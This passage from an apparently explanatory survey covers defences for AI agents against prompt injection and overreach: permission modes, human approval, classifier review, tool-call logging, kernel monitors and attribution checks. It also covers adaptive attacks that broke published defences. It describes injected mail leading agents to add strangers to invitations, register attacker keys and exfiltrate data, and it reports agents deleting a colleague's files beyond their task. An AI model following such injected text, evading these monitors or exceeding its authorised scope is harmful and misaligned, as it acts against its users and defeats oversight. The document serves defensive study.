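The main practical objection is that people want agents for recurring work. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar from the inbox every morning. It needs access to both, whether or not the user is awake to approve it. Meta accepts that such background jobs fit the Rule of Two badly, because human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Tabata adds that agents may keep working long after the user's last involvement and need more privileges as they learn more. MCP supports such long-running work with refresh tokens, which let software obtain new access tokens without asking the user to sign in again.

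The usual reply is to grant access for each task and revoke it immediately afterwards. The Forum calls this adaptive least privilege and considers it promising, but lists it among the open research questions. For the daily calendar update, ordinary scheduling software could hold the long-term permission. Each morning it would obtain a token that allows reading mail and creating events, but not sending mail. The token would expire after ten minutes, so it would be useless to anyone who stole it later.

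A hostile message in that morning's mail would still reach the agent while the token worked. Expiry limits how long an attacker has, but the agent can read a lot of old mail in ten minutes, and only narrower permissions limit what it can do in that time.

Open-ended requests such as "deal with my mail" are as hard to handle here as they are with Progent's policies, because the agent has to start with a few permissions and request more. ASD's ACSC and its partners say that agents should never change their own privileges, so a person or separate software has to decide whether to grant each request. The software would need a policy for the task, and a user who approves every request ends up giving the agent the broad access that the developer was trying to avoid.

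## The case for human approval of consequential actions

Policy checks and narrow permissions can't settle some questions, such as whether a department head approved a travel refund. Supporters of human approval would put those questions to the user, who knows what the request meant and may know facts that software can't check. On this view, an agent can read, search and draft freely but should stop and ask before it does anything consequential or hard to undo. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a confirmation step can catch errors from any cause, including flawed reasoning, misunderstood instructions and prompt injections.

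Suppose a user asks the mail assistant to write a summary and schedule a budget meeting, then sees a request to approve forwarding the finance team's message to a stranger. The user can refuse without knowing anything about security or working out which email prompted the request, but still has to read and understand it.

### Modes, rules and takeover

Coding agents let users choose how often they want to be asked. Claude Code has six permission modes, which Anthropic describes roughly as follows:

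| Mode | What the agent does |
| --- | --- |
| Manual | Asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network |
| Accept edits | Edits files in the project folder without asking, and runs common file commands there |
| Plan | Explores and presents a plan, and normally edits nothing until the user approves it |
| Auto | Submits actions to a second model, which reviews them in place of the user |
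| Don't ask | Runs routine reads and actions the user approved in advance, and refuses anything that would need a prompt |
| Bypass permissions | Runs nearly everything immediately, without prompts or safety checks |

Users can also write rules that allow a command, forbid it or require approval for it. A developer might allow the command that runs the project's tests and require approval before the agent publishes code. Rules that forbid a command apply in every mode. Users of OpenAI's Codex can similarly have it ask before any command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to go beyond its sandbox, or never.

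Browser agents tend to ask users to approve plans and kinds of action, since a list of permitted clicks would mean little. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the first pilot of Anthropic's Claude browser extension asked before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. In a later version, the user approves a plan, and the agent asks again before downloading a file or entering sensitive information into a page. It won't make purchases or permanently delete files at all. However, the extension's side panel now approves actions automatically by default. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also recommends letting the user interrupt the agent or take over from it.

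These controls don't always work as their labels suggest. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking. Claude's chatbot created an email draft without approval, even though the setting was "Needs approval".

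### What the request has to show

A user can give informed consent only if the request shows what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 cases an automatic setting had approved the action, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on files. A command that runs a setup script may be one short line, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

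*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the same weakness across products. File edits usually come with a preview of the changes, but most approval prompts show only a single line of raw command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could undo the action.

When the mail assistant asks for approval to send a message, the prompt should show the recipient's full address, the text and attachments, and a warning that the user can't unsend it. A prompt that only names the mail tool would be nearly useless. The harness should take these details from the tool call wherever possible, because a misled agent could write a misleading explanation. Showing what led to the request would also help. The tool call doesn't record which text prompted it, but a system with information-flow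 labels could at least warn that a stranger's email may have influenced it.

### How people respond to prompts

Users approve almost all of the actions that Claude Code asks permission to take. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they don't approve every kind of request as readily.

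Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that bypasses permissions.

Anthropic directly tested the attention of 1,053 paid professional testers as they worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that researchers were evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused only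 six of the commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring both checks would barely have improved on auto mode alone.

Anthropic was arguing for auto mode, and testers may take less care in an artificial project than with their own files. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline was measured across different people rather than in the same people over time. Still, 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

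People without a software background did better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. The 34 participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond those tasks. They stopped most attempts to post publicly that the user was travelling, but 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, because a user can welcome help they didn't request.

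A second group used automated review, which passed all seven excessive actions to the participants. They blocked 53.9%, even though they saw ten prompts instead of 18. A third group began by setting rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. They blocked about 40% overall. Sessions lasted around 11 minutes, too short to show what happens after weeks of prompts.

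*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides longer-term evidence from 11,429 code reviews in which 400 people assessed changes proposed by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their effort on detailed comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the same period, and the agents' changes didn't get smaller. Better code from agents might explain part of the rise, although approval rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with calendar time.

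Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has checked properly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the visible tests. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They caught half of the hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This last comparison is small, but it suggests that alertness fades quickly after a failure. The study tested whether programmers noticed mistakes in code, not signs of a hijacked agent.

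### Letting a second model approve

These findings have led developers to automate most approvals. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026 and has since extended that default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

In auto mode, the harness first applies the user's rules. It then allows most read-only actions and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Most of the remaining actions go to a classifier. Anthropic explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the results of its tools. Removing the prose prevents the agent's arguments from leading the classifier to a bad decision, and removing the results keeps out hostile text from files and web pages. A separate scan looks for such text before the agent reads it.

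The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, compared with 0.4% for the full process. Adding the second stage also increases the number of harmful actions that get through. The full process missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to exfiltrate data.

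In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change without mentioning that this could overwrite the project's history. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

Claude Code's auto mode still leaves some decisions to the user: actions for which the user's own rules require a prompt, tools whose developers have marked them as needing a person's answer, and the first attempt to read files outside the project folder. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user can also approve a blocked action in conversation, but has to name both the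 action and what makes it dangerous. Anthropic credits auto mode with stopping injected instructions as well as accidents.

OpenAI has a similar system for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven, and only three ended with a question to the user. In tests on artificial cases, the reviewing agent refused 90.3% of actions in which the agent had gone too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the system doesn't guarantee security.

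An independent test gave much worse results when users did not state their limits. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran three coding agents on 128 deliberately ambiguous maintenance tasks. In one, the user asked for old experimental files to be deleted without saying whose, and the agent tried to delete a colleague's. The automated checkers approved 13 of 24 excessive actions by Claude Code, 78 of 84 by Codex and 28 of 35 by Alibaba's Qwen Code.

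These figures are consistent with Anthropic's 89%, because Anthropic's test used obviously dangerous commands. In Yang and colleagues' test, 132 of the 143 excessive actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. When they added the missing limits to the requests, the checkers missed between 8% and 26% of those actions and wrongly blocked fewer permitted ones.

However, withholding tool results from the checker can hide information necessary to judge an action. A command to cancel a job may contain only an identification number, and the job's owner may appear only in an earlier result. In a common test with several models, checkers given the user's limits but not the tool results missed 60% of excessive cancellations. With the results included, they missed 4%. But an attacker's text could also enter through those results, so including them may make the checker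 easier to mislead even though it helps catch accidents.

### Too many decisions for one person

Critics argue that frequent approval prompts can be worse than no oversight, because everyone assumes somebody is checking. The Frontier Model Forum warns of an "illusion of oversight" when users ignore requests or click through them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats an agent as more autonomous than its official settings indicate if its supervisor approves everything as a formality. It recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they refuse, and planting incorrect proposals that software blocks before they take effect.

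Teams of agents make the problem harder. If ten agents each need a decision every two minutes, their user has 12 seconds for each one and no time for other work. The agents also share information, so a request that looks reasonable by itself may depend on another agent's mistake. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) notes that agents act quickly across many systems, which lets a small error spread. In Claude Code, the classifier reviews a job before one agent delegates it to another, checks each action during the job, and reviews the work again at the end. If the last review finds a problem, the delegating agent still receives the result, with a warning attached.

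### Saving approval for serious steps

Defenders of approval reply that these failures come from asking too often. They would reserve prompts for rare actions with serious consequences. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* lists financial transfers, deletion, use of credentials, changes to permissions and messages to outsiders, and recommends choosing a form of oversight for each. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

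Asking the user earlier may also help. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on the live web. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based oversight, but users' ability to stop such actions once they were visible did not improve as much. When Yang and colleagues reran their tasks with complete limits in the request, no agent attempted an excessive action in 384 runs, but ordinary users would rarely state their limits so completely. Approving a plan before the agent reads any mail also can't protect against a hostile message unless something later holds the agent to the plan.

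Someone also has to decide which actions are serious. Software can recognise a payment from the tool's name, but assessing a shell command may require the same fallible judgement that auto mode relies on. None of these experiments tested people who see only a few serious prompts a week, so it is uncertain how carefully such people would read the prompts. The division is fairly clear for the mail assistant, which could invite Priya without asking, since the user named her, and ask before sending anything to an address the user has never written to.

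## The case for recording and inspecting tool calls

Training, permission checks and human approval all aim to stop a harmful action before it happens, but each sometimes fails. Supporters of monitoring therefore want software to record every tool call, including the tool's name, the arguments and the time. Defenders can then compare the call with the user's request, stop it if there is still time, and otherwise work out what went wrong. They can see which call followed a misread email, even if they never learn exactly why the model misread it.

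Without a record of an agent's tool calls, a company may not be able to establish which call or decision caused a failure. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists this among the main threats to agents that work on a user's own files. The paper describes a harness, also called Agentao, that determines permissions, produces a structured event for each step and saves traces that people can replay. Its designers claim no formal safety guarantee.

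### What a useful record holds

A plain list of tool calls is not enough, because it can omit where the contents of each call came from. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that a log may show that an agent fetched a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the email's recipient or text came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

Suppose a user asks the mail assistant to summarise today's mail and book a budget meeting with Priya, and Priya later notices a stranger on the guest list. A useful record of the call that created the event could look like this:

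| Part of the record | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Request | "Summarise today's mail and book a meeting with Priya about the budget", typed by the user at 09:02 |
| Identity used | The assistant's own identity, acting for the user, with permission to change the calendar |
| Tool and arguments | Create an event called "Budget meeting" on Tuesday at 14:00, with Priya and an outside address as guests |
| Sources read beforehand | Messages 1 to 31, Priya's contact entry, this week's calendar |
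| Result | Event created and invitations sent to both guests |
| Approval | None, because the policy allowed new events without a prompt |

An investigator could reconstruct the incident from it as follows:

1. The identity confirms that the assistant created the event, not the user.
2. The request names Priya but not the second guest, so the user did not directly ask for the stranger to attend.
3. A search of everything the assistant had read finds the stranger's address in message 17 and nowhere else.
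4. Message 17 came from outside the company and contains an instruction to add that address.
5. The later entries show whether the assistant did anything else that the user had not requested, or saved part of message 17 to its memory.
6. The company cancels the invitation, deletes any saved note and searches other employees' logs for the same message.

Tracing earlier tool calls can uncover worse damage than the action first noticed. In an example from *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a code repository. Text on the release page leads the agent, between steps of this task, to register an attacker's access key and later to clear its own working memory. An investigator who starts from the cleared memory can trace the earlier calls, find the key and revoke it.

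AgentTracer automates this kind of search. It starts from a suspicious call and uses the agent's written reasoning to connect calls that served the same goal, even if they exchanged no data. It then marks calls whose action, target or conditions go beyond the request, and traces them back to the tool result through which the hostile text entered. When Yao and colleagues mixed logs of successful attacks with 9,000 harmless calls, AgentTracer found the correct entry point in 94.17% of cases. The logs have to include the agent's written reasoning, and the method assumes that the attacker can't alter them, so an operator has to store them where the agent can't write.

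A record also needs links between its parts. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied saved runs in which agents cited their sources by short labels. They gave two language models the logs, sometimes without the table showing which stored item each label meant. In 28 cases the answer depended on the missing table, and a Claude Sonnet model made unsupported claims in 26 of them. Twenty-two of those claims were correct guesses, but an investigator who accepted them would have had no evidence to cite. Supplying the table improved both models' findings.

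Even a complete record can't establish that message 17 caused the assistant to use the stranger's address, only that the address appeared in that message before the assistant used it.

### Where to inspect the calls

Software can inspect an agent's actions in the harness, at an MCP gateway, on the network or in the operating system. An MCP gateway is a server that relays calls between a company's agents and their MCP servers.

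| Point of inspection | What is visible | What is hidden | Evidence about the stranger's invitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harness | The request, the text the agent read, each tool call and its result | What a command or script does after it starts | The guest list, the request and message 17 |
| MCP gateway | Calls from many agents to MCP servers, with arguments and results | Built-in tools such as a shell, and usually the user's request | The guest list, but not what the user asked for |
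| Network | Destinations, times and amounts of data | The content of encrypted traffic, and anything that stays on the machine | A normal connection to the calendar provider |
| Operating system | Files opened, programs started and connections made on the machine | What happens inside a remote service | The same normal connection |

The harness is the best place to inspect the mail assistant's actions, because the invitation to the stranger and an ordinary invitation both travel over an encrypted connection to the same provider. But a coding agent's harness may log only one short command that runs a setup script, while the operating system can record every file and network address the script accesses.

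ClawGuard, the defence that Zhao and colleagues published in April 2026, works in the harness. Before each call, it replaces secrets such as access keys with placeholders, then compares the tool, file paths and network addresses with lists of what the user's task permits and forbids. It blocks the call if any item is forbidden and refers anything on neither list to the user. ClawGuard also has a language model inspect each skill file before its first use. It logs every decision with the call, the verdict and the time. The log has no field for what the agent had read beforehand, so an investigator could not trace the call to message 17 from the log alone.

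Averaged over five models, ClawGuard raised the share of failed attacks from hostile skill files by 30 percentage points, to 86.67%. In two sets of attacks through MCP tools, the share rose by 27 and 18 points, to 89.50% and 94.21%. Zhao and colleagues refused every request for approval during these tests, so the figures describe ClawGuard at its strictest. Most of the still-successful attacks they analysed changed the standards an agent applied in its ordinary work, for example by making it inflate its reviews of some websites, without any individual call looking out of place.

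ClawGuard also depends on the model it protects, which drafts the task's rules and evaluates the skill files. With the weakest model, ClawGuard raised the share of failed exfiltration attempts only from 41% to 67% on suspicious skills from a public repository.

### Monitoring from the kernel

Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, moved the inspection down to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program has to make a system call to the kernel whenever it opens a file or uses the network, however the model phrased its plan. Their monitor for Linux, Argus, appeared in November and works in roughly this way:

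1. Argus captures the user's request, accepting only text that matches what the user entered.
2. A language model lists the files and addresses in the request and what the agent may do with each. Ordinary code then removes any right to change or delete a file that the user's own words don't support.
3. Most file reads, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead immediately. Argus holds network transmissions, changes outside the folder and deletions of older files until it has checked them.
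4. If the rules don't settle the matter, a second language model compares the operation with the request. It must be at least 70% confident to allow the operation.
5. After a refusal, Argus ends the process that attempted the operation but leaves the agent running, so that it can find another way to do the task. After ten refusals it ends the session.

Argus also follows sensitive data between programs. If one program reads a password file and passes the contents to another, Argus marks both and requires a further check before the second can send anything to an address the user didn't name.

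Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus on 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones, using an agent that works entirely through shell commands:

| Model | Attack success without Argus | With Argus | Harmless runs with a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

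The reductions are large, but more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded on three of the four models. The perfect result for Claude Opus 4.7 is due more to the model than to Argus, because the model refused most of the attacks even without Argus. Argus did best against attacks that started unusual programs. It did much worse when hostile text came from files, search results or web pages, because those attacks used the same file reads and web requests as ordinary work. In six scenarios designed to probe its rules, Argus lowered attack success for only one model.

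Kashyap and colleagues exclude attacks that use only authorised operations, such as writing false content into a file that the user asked the agent to edit. Argus can't yet connect the actions of separate agents, and monitoring browser agents would require additional points of observation.

### How software judges a call

A monitor needs a way to decide which calls are suspicious. Fixed rules, like those in Progent, are fast and predictable but can't cover everything a user might legitimately want.

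Anomaly detection compares a call with the agent's past behaviour. If the assistant has created 400 calendar events and every guest was a colleague, an outside guest is unusual enough to flag. This method needs no list of known attacks. But a user's first meeting with a new client looks just as unusual, and a hostile call that resembles everyday work won't be flagged.

A second model can compare each call with the user's request, as Claude Code's auto mode does. Zhao and colleagues rebuilt an earlier defence of this type, Task Shield, which blocks actions that don't contribute to the user's instructions. Across their skill and MCP tests, the share of attacks it stopped was on average 10.57 percentage points lower than ClawGuard's. A hostile tool description can make an unwanted action look like part of the user's task, which makes the action hard for a second model to flag.

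He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, test whether untrusted content caused the call. They define the "control effect" of that content on a call $c$ as

$$\mathrm{CE}(c)=\log p(c)-\log p_0(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability that the model makes the call after reading the original content, and $p_0(c)$ is the probability if the content supplied the same facts but no longer steered the model. Suppose the probability of inviting Priya falls from 0.90 to 0.85. The effect is then about 0.06, so the content hardly mattered. If the probability of inviting the stranger falls from 0.90 to 0.01, the effect is 4.5, which suggests that something in the mail was driving the call.

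Commercial models don't provide the probabilities needed to calculate this directly, so AttriGuard runs the agent's model a second time. Another language model first rewrites the emails so that commands become neutral statements about what the text contains. The agent's model then receives the same request and action history, but with the rewritten emails. AttriGuard blocks the original call if the second run doesn't use the same tool, and allows it if the tool and arguments match. If only the arguments differ, a judge model checks whether the original call still fits the request. If the second run invited only Priya, for example, the judge would check the call inviting the stranger.

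He and colleagues reported no successful attacks on any of four models in AgentDojo's fixed tests, after removing 62 of the 944 attack cases. The removed cases were mainly ones in which the user told the agent to follow instructions in outside content. With weaker rewriting, attack success on GPT-4.1-mini rose from zero to 12.17%. When an automated attacker knew the defence and could revise its attempts, 4 of 61 cases succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6 of 61 on Llama 3.3. In every successful case, the attacker's goal could pass for a helpful part of the user's task.

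### Influence and authority

Outside content often has to influence a legitimate tool call. For example, a user may name a payee and rely on the agent to look up the account number. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested how monitors treat such calls.

One experiment used 24 pairs of cases in which the action stayed the same and only the source of one detail changed. On a score that measures how far untrusted text supports a tool call, all 24 actions looked more like attacks when the detail came from a legitimate tool. This harmless change moved the average score further than replacing the action with an unauthorised one did.

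AttriGuard had trouble with the same cases. In repeated trials it blocked 47.1% of authorised calls and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Its later judge was stricter with unauthorised calls, but fewer of them reached it. AgentWatcher, which applies written rules to the most influential text, distinguished authorised from unauthorised calls fairly well when outside text agreed with the user's request. When the text conflicted with the request, it flagged every call, authorised or not.

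AttriGuard performed better in tests of complete tasks. With conflicting text present, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without the defence and 2.9% with it. AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised calls, and the agent then completed the authorised action in 12 of those cases. It also blocked nine authorised calls, and the agent never recovered from these. Ahad and colleagues also found that some later calls went unchecked in the version they tested. They conclude that influence is useful evidence, but that a monitor must separately check whether the user authorised the action.

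SARA, the system described in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, already separates the two questions. It records which outside text first suggested an action or a value and keeps that origin on record for the rest of the task, so the stranger's address doesn't become more trustworthy when it reappears in a later tool result.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

A detector that sounds accurate can still produce mostly false alarms, because hostile calls are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a month, of which ten are hostile. Its monitor detects 90% of hostile calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each month, it would catch nine hostile calls, miss one, and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

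If $h$ is the share of calls that are hostile, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the chance that a given alarm is real is

$$\frac{hd}{hd+(1-h)f}=\frac{0.0001\times 0.9}{0.0001\times 0.9+0.9999\times 0.01}\approx 0.9\%.$$

At five minutes per alarm, staff would spend about 84 hours a month to find nine attacks. A better detection rate hardly helps, since even a perfect one would add only a single real alarm. The company gains much more by reducing false alarms or checking fewer calls. Suppose that only 2,000 of the calls send, pay or delete something, and that all ten hostile calls are among them:

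| What the monitor checks | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100,000 calls | 1% | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| All 100,000 calls | 0.1% | 9 | About 100 | 8% |
| Only the 2,000 consequential calls | 1% | 9 | About 20 | 31% |

The company could still record the other 98,000 calls for later investigation without asking anyone to review them, but it might not notice a hijacked agent until the agent tried to do something serious.

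Published tests are often too small to show whether a monitor would be workable at this scale. Argus raised no false alarms in 43 harmless scenarios with GPT-5.1, but a monitor that wrongly flagged almost 7% of such runs would have about a one in 20 chance of raising none. Anthropic's 0.4% false-alarm rate for auto mode is better evidence because it comes from 10,000 real calls. At that rate, the invented company would get about 400 false alarms a month.

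False alarms also do more harm when the monitor blocks calls automatically, because they can ruin a legitimate task. He and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm flagged calls instead, which brings back the problem of people approving prompts without reading them.

### Privacy, delay, cost and misled judges

A record detailed enough to explain the stranger's invitation has to contain private mail or point to it, which makes the log worth stealing. ClawGuard removes the secrets it recognises from each call before logging it. Pattern matching works for access keys, which have a standard form, but it is unlikely to catch a confidential remark about a colleague's salary. Yun and colleagues note that a table linking labels to stored items adds none of the documents' text. A company could therefore keep the links in an ordinary log and the mail under stricter access controls, although an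 investigator would eventually need both.

Inspection also takes time. AttriGuard increased the average time per task from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds with Gemini and from 14.2 to 41.2 seconds with Llama. He and colleagues call this moderate, and it is well below the 165 and 105 seconds they measured for CaMeL. AttriGuard's delay would matter little for a morning summary but would irritate users in a live conversation. Kashyap and colleagues report that Argus takes an average of 21.2 milliseconds to attach its monitor when the agent starts, but this excludes the wait while a second model judges an operation. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully measure delay.

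The amount of computation required depends heavily on the method. ClawGuard used about 5% more tokens on average, since most of its checks are ordinary code. AttriGuard roughly doubled Llama's input tokens because it runs the agent's model again at each step that proposes a tool call.

A language model acting as the judge can also be misled. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* cites earlier work in which hostile text manipulated models meant to detect it. He et al. respond that AttriGuard's judge receives only the user's request, the proposed call and the alternatives from the second run. Their automated attacker tried to influence the defence's own models but never succeeded. However, the model that rewrites the emails has to read the hostile text in full.

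Kashyap and colleagues assume that their judge will make mistakes. The judge receives a structured record instead of the web page or email, though file names and commands in that record may still contain an attacker's words. Argus refuses the operation if the judge doesn't return a verdict in time. But one wrongly approved transmission is enough to leak a password, and because Argus reuses verdicts within a session, a wrong approval can also let through later operations that match the first in type, target and exposure to sensitive data.

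## Do defences hold when attackers adapt to them?

Most of the attack success rates that designers publish for their own defences come from static tests, which use attacks chosen in advance. A real attacker can change a failed attack and try again, and adaptive tests allow for this. Filters and specially trained models have usually done much worse in adaptive tests than in static ones. External checks on tool calls have held up better so far, but far fewer people have tried to break them.

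### How AgentDojo scores an agent

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the benchmark behind many of the published figures. Each of its four simulated settings has invented data, tools that read or change the data, and user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file. Each setting also has injection tasks, which are attacker goals such as sending money to the attacker's account. The software plants an instruction to pursue one of these goals in material that the agent has to read for the user's task, in a place where an outsider could plausibly write.

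The first version paired every user task with every injection task in the same setting:

| Setting | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Later versions of AgentDojo contain more than 900 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal. The benchmark first runs each user task without an attack to measure utility, the share of tasks the agent completes. It then runs the pairs to measure attack success, the share in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, and utility under attack, the share in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. Ordinary code checks the simulated world afterwards, for instance to see whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge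 because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

An agent can have a low attack success rate without resisting attacks. In the original tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models often failed at the malicious task even when they tried to follow the injected instructions.

### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

AgentDojo's standard attack is a single published template, so developers can train a filter on similar texts and adjust it until it blocks every attack built from the template. The filter may then have learned the template's wording without becoming any better at recognising hostile requests that are worded differently.

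Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks. According to *AutoPI* (2026), however, researchers still measure most reported attack success rates against a fixed set of texts.

Ma and colleagues recount that many earlier defences for image classifiers scored well against fixed attacks but failed once attackers adapted. A later study broke 13 defences whose designers had already run adaptive tests. Designers are not always the best people to attack their own work, and an attack can fail because it is weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method for agents, does not treat its own attacker's failures as evidence of robustness. The automated attacker never succeeded against most combinations of model and defence, so it had no successes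 to learn from.

### From 11% to 81%

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was then among the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the workspace tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back, so the result doesn't depend on tuning each attack to one request. The success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about an agent's setting.

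CAISI also found that success rates varied widely with the attacker's goal. The average over five goals was 57%, but these ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Attacks often succeeded in getting the agent to download and run a malicious program, which is much more serious than sending the email. The model is now old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models, and the gap between the two sets of attacks is the more lasting result.

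### Twelve broken defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (October 2025) did the same on a larger scale in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They took 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, and chose the attack method they thought most likely to work against each one.

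| Defence | Approach | Designed against | Success of the adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised prompt | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
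| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter text | Prompt injection | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters text | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks for a secret signal | Prompt injection | Above 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | Prompt injection | 95%, or 76% without knowledge of the defence |

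A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to get forbidden content out of a model. RPO and Circuit Breakers were built to stop jailbreaks, and Nasr and colleagues tested them on requests for harmful content. Later papers sometimes overlook the difference between jailbreaks and prompt injection. Narisetty and colleagues, for instance, cite the results for all 12 defences as evidence about prompt injection. Of the ten that aren't jailbreak defences, eight were beaten by attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time. However, StruQ and Data Sentinel were tested on text-processing tasks, not on agents with tools.

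Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. The automated attack succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario in the set. Combining several filters did not solve the problem either. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

The team assumed that attackers had ample computing power, and some attackers could see a filter's internal score. The team wanted to find out whether anyone could break a defence at all, not how much work it would take. A company that mainly faces opportunists would probably see lower rates of successful attacks. The pessimistic assumption makes more sense for a company whose agent can move large sums, since somebody will find the effort worthwhile.

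Nasr and colleagues found strong evidence against using prompts, filters or training alone as defences. They did not test CaMeL, FIDES, Progent or any other system that checks tool calls outside the model, so their results do not show whether those systems withstand adaptive attacks.

### External checks under an adaptive attacker

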